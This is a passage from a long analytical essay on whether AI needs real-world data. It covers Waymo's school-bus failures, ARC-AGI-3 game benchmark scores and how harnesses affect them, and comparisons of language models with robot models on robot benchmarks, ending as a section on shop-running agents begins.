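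A lack of data may not explain the failures. In the school-bus cases, the cars had usually slowed or stopped before going on too soon, so their sensors had probably detected the bus. By then Waymo also had plenty of examples to learn from, including video from the buses, yet the violations continued for months. The software may have learned how traffic behaves near buses without learning anything equivalent to the reason for stopping, which is that children may cross. That would fit the theorem that an agent robust to every shift must have learned a causal model. But nobody outside the company can check this, and a badly set priority, like the one mentioned in the construction-zone filing, would produce the same behaviour.

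### The teenager's twenty hours

LeCun often contrasts driverless cars with a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. By early 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over. That is about 33,000 times as far as the teenager, not counting simulation. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix later that year.

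The comparison is unfair to the car in some respects. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a poor driver. In the United States, teenagers are in fatal crashes nearly three times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, and many states require 50 hours of supervised practice before granting a licence. Waymo's cars had to be safe enough to carry strangers. Surveys of American bus drivers also suggest that people illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, though a teenager who does this usually knows the rule and is impatient or distracted.

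Even so, the gap in practice is too large for these adjustments to close. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already knows how objects behave and only has to learn the controls and the rules. Most of that knowledge came from sixteen years of doing other things. The teenager has also ridden in cars, read signs and crossed roads as a child, and can follow an instruction such as "stay behind the bus until its lights go off" the first time they hear it.

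This supports the claim that AI lacks experience of the world, but it counts against the idea that more real-world data of any kind will supply it. A Waymo car has better sensors than a person and far more hours on the road than any person will ever have. It has no experience of anything else, and its engineers never trained it to do anything else, so it would be surprising if it had become general. A defender of the claim can fairly say they never meant driving data. But then the variety of the data is what matters, and a collection of recorded video may be more varied than a million hours of driving.

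## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

A robotaxi has little freedom to experiment, but a person starting an unfamiliar video game can try almost anything. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts AI systems in that player's position. Its 135 small games come with no instructions, so a system has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. This tests the acquisition gap at the second grade of access, simulated interaction. The system gets its data about each game by acting, and none of that data comes from the physical world.

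### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn a system can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game changes only when the system acts. The official prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" but gives no hint of what winning involves. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules the player has met so far.

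The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. They also tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. The public can play 25 of the new games, and the foundation tests companies' models on another 55 that it has not released.

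Pressing a key in one of these games is like holding X at 1 on one of the coin machines. It is more informative because the games have no randomness, so a single press shows what the key does in that situation. But a player has far more actions to choose from. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells, and the player has to guess which are worth trying.

### Scoring against people

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions and without having seen the game before. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it, and six or more people finished many of the games. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it.

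The human baseline for a level is the number of actions that the median player needed, counting only the players who completed it. If h is that number and a is the number of actions the system needed, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)².

A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so the system can think for as long as it likes. It can earn slightly more than full marks by beating the baseline, but the paper treats any value of h/a above 1.15 as 1.15. The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For example, a system might play a game of five levels like this:

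| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5 |

Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 27%. It finished four of the five levels and never took more than twice as many actions as the baseline. If it had matched the baseline on all four, it would have scored 67%.

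To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as people need on a level, so any completed level earns at least about 4% of its full score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best company model at the March release, scored 0.50%, so the levels it completed can't have carried much more than an eighth of the total weight. Its score was low mostly because it failed to finish levels, not because it finished them slowly.

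That 0.50% comes from the April version of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the scores as first published, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%.

### From half a percent to nearly all of it

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act.

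The first of Astra's scores comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which discards the model's private reasoning after each move and passes on only the notes the model chose to write. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses two features OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises the earlier part of a long game instead of cutting it off.

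The second harness grew out of a complaint by OpenAI, which was surprised by GPT-5.6 Sol's low result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model, with both settings on, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, while OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

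François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings open to every customer are acceptable. The ARC Prize foundation still treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test, because every company's model works under the same minimal conditions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Equal conditions are a good reason to use the Standard harness for ranking companies, but a weaker reason to use it for comparing models with people, because the human players had no scratch pad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

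The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, far above its 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to keep, which suggests that most of the gain came from a better record of the game so far. Neither harness gave Astra any information about the rules, so it lost the other 37 points on the Standard harness because it failed to retain data it had already gathered.

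The table shows the same pattern in later models. Their scores on the Standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news article about the foundation's annual competition. The other later scores come from the list in ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't include the harness used for each one. If Faisal's 81.2% is right, the list's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 must come from the second harness.

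| Model | Month of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

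Companies may have trained their models on similar games, so it is hard to tell how much of this progress reflects a general ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on that type of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

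The foundation had already seen signs of such training on its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own number code for colours while solving one, without being told the code. If the models also trained on games like these, their scores exaggerate how well they would handle an unfamiliar setting. Such training would not support the case for real-world data, however, because the practice games would also have been simulated.

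### The notes that Astra kept

On the Standard harness, the notes that Astra passed forward became very compact. In one game it recorded the positions of the controls in entries such as "rotate=(49,18)" and wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a moving part. In another it recorded the turn number, where the player was, which way it faced and what it was carrying. ARC Prize describes these notes as a symbolic model of the game, in a shorthand that Astra invented as it played. Opus 5 did something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections.

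The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and the patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what the game showed. Other researchers now design agents to work this way. *Schema* (2026) describes agents that learn how an unknown environment works by writing its rules as a program, and tests them on all 183 levels of the public games.

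A note that clicking on a certain cell rotates a part is a prediction about an action, so it belongs to Bareinboim and colleagues' layer of doing. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits made no comparable predictions, because it only had to continue a sequence. Astra had to choose actions several steps ahead, and a plan of three changes in a fixed order fails if Astra is wrong about what any of them does. Richens, Abel and colleagues' theorem about long-range goals gives reason to expect this, though it fits the games only loosely, because part of a game's state may be hidden and there are some moves that later moves can't undo.

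Such notes don't always reflect what drives a model's choices. Here they probably did, because little else carried over from one move to the next. Astra's success is therefore good evidence of causal understanding of these games. Such understanding is easier to reach in these games than in a laboratory. When GPT-5 designed protein mixtures for Ginkgo, it had to cope with noisy measurements and ingredients it had varied together. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can change one thing, see the exact result and press undo.

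The games also don't answer Marcus Thomas's objection that an experiment can't supply the idea it tests, because they require only a small set of ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics. The foundation plans to test something closer to his point with ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says is aimed at tasks that require new ideas and should appear in early 2027.

### The argument over "the AGI era"

When Greg Brockman suggested in September that the AGI era had begun, OpenAI's announcement was promoting the 99.9% score. Many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

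ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize had linked the games to the real world more strongly, writing in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation "are the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". The two positions are compatible if the skills needed to pass the games are necessary but not sufficient for real-world tasks.

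The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about language models, also doubted in "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" that the result would carry over to open-ended real-world tasks. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Brockman may be right about Astra, but this benchmark can't establish it, because it tests grid puzzles rather than economically valuable work.

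### Learning without the physical world

The result is strong evidence against the version of the claim in which causal understanding requires physical experiments. Astra closed the acquisition gap in these games by working out what it didn't know, acting to find out and using the answers. It did this without a body or any measurement of the physical world.

Astra also learned from less experience than people did. On the second harness, with maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. LeCun's comparison of driverless cars with a teenager had the opposite result. However, the foundation paid its players a fixed fee and a bonus for each game they finished, so they had no financial reason to use fewer moves. Astra could also think at length before each move, and it cost about $315 a game, compared with about $13 for a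 person before bonuses.

Astra presumably learned from text and pictures about falling, colliding and hiding objects, which is the knowledge the games assume. Its success shows that stored data can be enough when a system can then experiment in a simulator, not that a system can do without data about the world. Nobody has compared Astra with a version trained on text alone, so we don't know whether the pictures were essential. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a model's experience with images may matter even for games made of coloured squares.

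In March, the foundation had drawn the opposite conclusion from a test with a harness built at Duke University. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the harness and 0% without it, so it could evidently read the grid. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness, so it is unclear whether it misread the grid or misunderstood the rules.

The benchmark barely tests the integration gap, because a system receives only one kind of data and never has to match a sound with a picture or an object's weight with its shape. It also doesn't test intentionality in the sense of lasting aims. Astra had to work out what each game rewards, but the prompt had already told it to win, and its notes applied only to the game in progress. Playing doesn't change the model's weights, so it would have to learn the same game again the next day.

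The games also put no time pressure on the model, because nothing in them moves while it thinks. A system that drives a car or controls a robot has to act while other things are moving, and it often can't undo a mistake.

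## Language models and robot models on the same robots

During 2026, engineers began using two different kinds of system to control the same robots. A robot model is a neural network trained on robot data to turn camera images and instructions into movements. A general language model has learned mostly from text and pictures, and until recently few people expected one to control a robot arm by itself. Each kind wins some of the comparisons, depending largely on the task, even though the robot models should win if contact with the physical world is what current AI lacks. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, only the robot models have had that contact.

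### Learning from an operator's hands

Most robot models learn by imitation. A person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the person's commands many times a second. Training then adjusts the network until its commands resemble the operator's. In the simplest version, it minimises the sum over all recorded moments of

‖π(oₜ, ℓ) − aₜ‖²

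Here oₜ is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded at time t, ℓ is the written instruction, aₜ is the operator's command, and π is the network. These recordings are interventional data because they contain an action and its results.

Recordings of good operators, like footage of good game players, contain few mistakes and recoveries. Once a network trained on them strays a little, it faces a situation that the recordings don't cover, and its next command is likely to be worse. A network with a 1% chance of straying at each step would complete a 200-step task without straying only about 13% of the time.

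*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes the dominant design, the vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and text and produces movements directly. Developers usually start from a network that already relates pictures to words. The company Physical Intelligence built its π0, released in October 2024, on a small Google model of that kind, then trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Robot models are therefore trained on text and pictures too. The comparison is between a small model with robot data and an enormous language model that has, as far as anyone has disclosed, little or none.

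Robot models are small because they have to run fast. π0 can send an arm up to 50 commands a second, and Wang and Sun note that its successor, π0.5, and a rival called GO-1 each have fewer than 5 billion parameters for speed.

### How little robot data there is

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text that trains a large language model. No comparable data set exists for robots. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest data sets in robot research held a few tens of hours in 2023. Open X-Embodiment, which pooled recordings from 21 institutions and 22 kinds of robot, reached about 2,000 hours. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, collected more than 100,000 hours in 2025, or a little over 11 years of continuous recording.

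Hours of data, like LeCun's bytes, don't measure how much there is to learn, but robot data is still hard to collect. Text already existed when engineers wanted it, whereas someone has to record each hour of robot data in real time, with a robot and often an operator.

Pooling recordings from different robots has worked better than one might expect. Karl Pertsch, an organiser of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that one robot could pick up a Coke can after training that included other robots' recordings of Coke cans, though its own recordings contained none.

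Little of the data is multimodal in any strong sense. An exception is RH20T, a collection of more than 110,000 robot sequences begun by Hao-Shu Fang. It records force, touch and sound as well as images, for tasks such as plugging in a USB cable or cutting vegetables, where the camera shows little of what matters. Wang and Sun observe that typical robot models take in only images and text. They placed the field in 2025 between levels 1 and 2 on their five-level scale, whose top level is a robot that can meet any everyday human need.

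### What more robot data buys

In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced GEN-0, a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. The company reported that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law, with each doubling of the data cutting the error by the same fraction. Its smallest networks stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion parameters or more kept improving.

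Generalist's power law resembles the early history of language models, but improving along a power law can take a lot of data. If each doubling of the data removed 10% of the error, cutting the error to a tenth would take 22 doublings, or about four million times as much data. Generalist's actual rate may be better than in this example. But the error measures how well the model predicts recorded movements, and we can't tell from a lower error alone how many more tasks the robot will complete.

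Physical Intelligence's results suggest that variety in the training data matters. To train its π0.5 model, the company collected about 400 hours of recordings from a mobile robot in roughly 100 homes and mixed them with a much larger amount of other data. It then tested the robot in homes it had never entered, and the robot performed better there when the training data covered more homes. Later in 2025 the company reported that video of people doing chores helped its models only after they had trained on enough varied robot data, which may mean that robots learn more from watching once they have some experience of moving.

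Robot models still often fail when their surroundings change. LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 test, moved the camera and changed the arm's starting position in a popular set of simulated tasks. Models that had succeeded 95% of the time fell below 30%. LIBERO-Plus also found that many of them largely ignored the written instruction, presumably because the scene alone had been enough to identify the task in training. The drop can be smaller on a physical arm. According to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), covering the camera lowered the success rate of Nvidia's robot model GR00T by 22 percentage points. Training on real movements does not make a system robust if the recordings cover only a narrow range of scenes. The video generators that had seen balls at only some speeds had the same problem.

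### How a language model moves an arm

Language models have been used in robotics since 2022, when Google's SayCan used one to break a request into small steps. If asked to clean up a spill, the model could identify fetching a rag as the first step, and separate software carried out each step. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes a change in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, without relying on a robot model. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm and some paintbrushes, and by its fifth attempt it had made a convincing painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

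A typical system of this kind works in a loop.

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, the current camera images, and the measured positions of the arm and gripper.
2. The model replies with a command, such as a position for the gripper, or with a short program that issues several.
3. The harness checks that the arm can carry out the command, calculates the joint angles needed to reach the position, and moves the arm.
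4. The harness returns new images and, in some systems, the distance between where the arm was told to go and where it stopped.
5. The model compares the result with what it wanted, then corrects the movement, tries another approach or declares the task finished.

The third step is geometry that engineers worked out decades ago, and it means the model doesn't have to know anything about motors. Anthropic has tested its models at several levels of control, from commanding the torque of each motor, to writing a controller or training one by trial and error, to giving high-level directions to a robot model that carries out the movements. Saying that a language model "controls a robot" can mean any of these.

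The simulated benchmark RoboColiseum shows how much the loop matters. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four language models on identical scenes and instructions through one shared harness, Agent2Act. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reports the results of removing parts of the harness. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed, success on instruction tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of earlier steps, the system put a block in a box in two of four layouts, while the complete system succeeded in all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but then repeated the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

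These are small samples, but the second result matches the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Astra lost points because it did not retain what it had already found out. A larger training set would not have supplied the missing information in either case, because the information was about that particular block and box.

### Three bottles and a change of controls

Tests on physical robots address the question most directly, and one of them shows how hard it is to measure a model apart from its harness. Robocurve, a Y Combinator-backed start-up that builds real-world tests for AI, asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with physical arms. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls. With new controls, which let it set the speed of a movement and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10. If the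 two sets of controls were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

*Embodied First Exam* (2026), a simulated benchmark covering 47 robots, cites a similar earlier finding. In a test called CaP-X, the success of coding agents depended on the abstractions the designers provided, that is, on whether the agent could call a ready-made "grasp" command or had to build one from smaller pieces. Some of the physical competence in these systems therefore comes from the people who wrote the tools.

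### Reasoning about a task and carrying it out

Simulated tests can cover many more tasks. RoboDojo has 42 for a two-armed robot, in five groups (generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open tasks), and Astra briefly led its ranking in September. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at the individual tasks and found that Astra did very well where the difficulty lay in the instruction, such as arranging numbered tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best robot models were better at precise movements but couldn't cope with changes in meaning. With a few more tasks like the tube rack, Astra would not have ranked first.

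Test conditions also limit how well a language model performs. *JustRUA* (2026), a study that tries to separate GPT-6's skill with robots from the effect of its interface, notes that RoboDojo's official harness keeps only the images from the last two observations and ends each episode after at most 500 control steps. Keeping so few images could lower a model's score on tests of memory.

RoboColiseum showed the same split with newer models. 华尔街见闻 reports overall scores of 76.28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 75.99% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap too small to rank them. All four language models beat the robot models at following instructions and spatial understanding, but they lost to a robot model called Paimon on general manipulation, which includes opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

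A language model can recognise an object and still fail to use what it knows about it. When told to lift a pot with two arms, one model identified the pot but took hold of it clumsily. It lifted the pot steadily after the researchers added a hint to use the handles. Any of these models could explain what pot handles are for, but this one hadn't applied that knowledge to the movement. Similarly, the language models of 2025 knew Newton's law but failed to use it on a list of unlabelled forces.

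Noise and blocked lenses lowered every language model's score, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5. Both models were presumably trained on vast numbers of images, so the quantity of images alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### A humanoid in front of a washing machine

A year earlier, language models were poor at this sort of work. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested them on steering a robot through a delivery task. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models tuned for embodied reasoning did no better than the rest.

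In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a harder test, AA-Robotics-Sim, in which no robot models took part. It uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The language model writes and runs code to direct the robot, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. For each of ten tasks, the model practises five times in different scenes and may keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and lighting.

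GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. Astra completed 61 of its 100 episodes and earned its other 10 points from partial credit on the rest. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models could walk the robot through a warehouse without moving a package.

No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Laurente-Ticong notes that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms and never closed its fingers round it. In a separate trial, the instructions described a dish as fragile, and seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

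A robot needs more information while it handles laundry than while it plays the piano. If it knows where a piano key is, it can press the key without touch sensing, because the key stays in place. A shirt changes shape as soon as something touches it, and the robot's hand hides part of it.

Longer jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the first results of Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November, which sets complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. When nine language models controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot, none completed any of the 16 workflows. They did better without a body of limited reach. Given free-floating grippers and a camera that could go anywhere, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one.

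Zero completed workflows is unsurprising given the success rate on single steps. With the scene already prepared, Fable 5.2 succeeded in 46 of 80 single-step attempts, or 57.5%. If failures were independent, a system with that success rate at each step would complete a five-step workflow about 6% of the time. Modest gains in reliability would raise that rate quickly, and at 90% per step the system would complete more than half of its workflows.

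### Minutes and dollars

None of these scores measure speed, the most obvious difference between a language model and a person. In RoboColiseum, the complete system averaged 32.5 minutes and 16.7 decisions per task, or nearly two minutes per decision. The table gives time and cost where the sources include them.

| Test | Time | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks on RoboDojo's physical robots, best language model | about 30 minutes per completed task | $115 per completed task |
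| Three bottles, original controls | 16.6 minutes (median) | $164.34 per attempt |
| Three bottles, new controls | 4 minutes (median) | $12.72 per attempt |

Half the attempts with the original bottle controls failed, so each success cost about $329, compared with $12.72 with the new controls. The cost fell 96% with the same model, so much of the expense came from running a very large network again before every small movement. Today's costs are therefore poor evidence of what next year's will be.

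Robot models are faster than language models but still much slower than people. The company Positronic runs PhAIL, a leaderboard that tests robot models on real hardware at moving goods from one bin to another, which Nebius, a partner in the project, calls commercially representative work. In April 2026, the best of the four open models tested worked at 5% of human speed and needed help from a person about every four minutes, according to *Nebius Build Berlin*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, judges robots on reliability, speed, cost and how well they transfer to new places and objects. It notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use today follow a script or a remote operator, so most don't rely on either kind of model.

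Slowness also limits what a robot can do. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, which doesn't matter when it is picking up a pen that lies still, but makes it too slow to catch one rolling off a table. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra won't take over robotics because it is too slow and far too large to run on the robot itself if the internet connection drops. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it entirely possible that one large model would eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

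### An index that doubles every five weeks

A company called Playground combines many of these benchmarks into the Robot Intelligence Index. It works like a chess rating, in which the difference between two systems gives the odds that one outscores the other on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^((R₁ − R₂) / 400)

π0 has a rating of about 1250 and GPT-6.2 Astra 2051, which makes the odds about 100 to 1 in Astra's favour. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

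The new pace rests on very few observations. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days, which multiplied the leader's odds by five. Those odds rose a little more than ninefold over the three months, so all other gains slightly less than doubled them, which is not far above the old trend. Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower rate. A curve fitted to two releases from two companies is a weak basis for a forecast. Playground forecasts that if the new pace lasted a year, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's physical robots, taking about 3 minutes and costing about $12 per task. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter.

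Today it finishes one in ten. The rating compares systems with each other, so a system can be favored 100 to 1 over π0 and still fail most of its tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground sells evaluations and gains from interest in its index, but anyone can check the underlying benchmarks, and the rise is too large to dismiss.

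### Where the skill came from

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that real-world and multimodal data separates narrow AI from AGI, unless the language models were trained on undisclosed data of that kind. They might have been, since no company has published the contents of its training data in enough detail to tell.

Playground believes that the laboratories now train their models specifically on robot use, because some models have much higher robot ratings than their coding scores predict. A language model usually controls a robot by writing code, so models that code better should also control robots better. This is mostly true across 21 language models, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points above. Adjusting for general ability as well leaves gaps of 362 and 186.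 Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose from 79 to 86 and the robot rating rose by 317 points.

So something besides coding improved, though not necessarily because of robot data. Understanding Robots connects Astra's ability to its progress in three-dimensional computer modelling of houses, circuit boards and a car's transmission. That would be entirely digital practice at placing objects in space. Playground acknowledges that its public results can't yet identify the cause.

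After Claude Opus 4.7 improved at directing robot dogs, Anthropic wrote that the progress was "not the result of a concerted effort" in robotics and had come from more general scaling. The statement predates Fable 5.2, the model whose rating stands out, so it doesn't explain the later jump. It does support the weaker conclusion that a good part of the ability transferred from data about other things.

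Better harnesses explain some of the rest, as the bottle example shows. They can't easily explain the gain on AA-Robotics-Sim, where GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 on the same tasks under the same rules. They could explain part of the gain on the index if the newer models were run on its benchmarks with better software than the older ones.

I can't usefully rank these explanations without the training records, but one prediction separates them. If the advantage comes from undisclosed robot data, it should shrink on robots and grippers unlike any that a company could have trained on. The thin evidence available leans the other way. In RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra put away chess pieces with four different robot bodies through the same harness. However, the task is simple, and all four robots are commercial designs that might appear in any robot dataset.

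### What a camera can't feel

Language models and robot models both fail at the point of contact with objects, though robot models fail there less. With a dexterous hand, Astra could approach and touch a bowl but not pick it up, even after the researchers described the geometry of the fingers and palm. It held a phone and a network cable but couldn't line either up with the socket. RH20T's designers recorded force and touch for tasks like these. Fang told Davison that such recordings let a model learn when contact happens and how it develops, which pictures alone don't show.

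Robot models, which have at least imitated people making contact with objects, are better than language models at pouring and at putting tubes in racks. This is the best evidence in robotics for the view that real-world and multimodal data separate narrow AI from AGI. The missing information is physical and comes from a sense other than sight, and a system has to combine it with what the camera shows.

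But language models' weakness at precise tasks could come from slow control rather than missing data. A person whose glass starts to slip tightens their grip in about a tenth of a second. A system that thinks for several seconds between commands would drop the glass even with perfect sensors in its fingertips, because it would react too late. The two explanations call for different remedies, and nobody has yet compared them by having the same language model attempt the same grasp with and without touch, and with and without a fast low-level controller. The weakness may also be temporary. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months.

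A language model can avoid this problem by training a faster network to control the robot instead of controlling it directly. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. A coding agent first sets up a workspace with some human help, writing software that resets the scene and judges success from a few minutes of example video. Then, working alone, it reads research papers, chooses a training method, runs the resulting network on a real two-armed robot and uses the outcome to decide what to change. Eight such stations shared their results through version-control software. The trained networks reached up to 99% success at sorting pins into a box, cutting a cable tie and pushing a T-shaped block into position. Using eight agents instead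 of one cut the time needed for the block task from about five hours to two.

Here a language model uses a physical robot to close the acquisition gap. It decides what it needs to know, gets the data and gains a lasting skill, though the skill is stored in a second network and the agent's own weights don't change. The project also shows why the fourth grade of access differs from the second. All three coding agents the researchers tried, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real table. The researchers attribute the failures to friction, the robot's behaviour and the block's motion, none of which the simulator reproduced quite accurately.

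Pertsch expects the shortage of robot data to ease once robots do paid work, because the income would cover the cost of recording. Goldberg similarly proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to deploy, then learning from what they record. The harnesses that let Astra move an arm are a version of that engineering, and every attempt, including those that left shirts on the chair, produces a recording with the robot's actions attached.

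## Language-model agents running a shop

Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has let language models run real shops with live access to customers and money. A model steering a robot arm works on a task for a few minutes, until the block is in the box or the attempt has failed. A shop has no such end point, so the model has to keep making money for weeks while customers ask for favours, deliveries arrive late and earlier decisions are forgotten. The shops test intentionality in the sense of pursuing a goal, not in the sense of having thoughts about something.

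### What would count as having an aim

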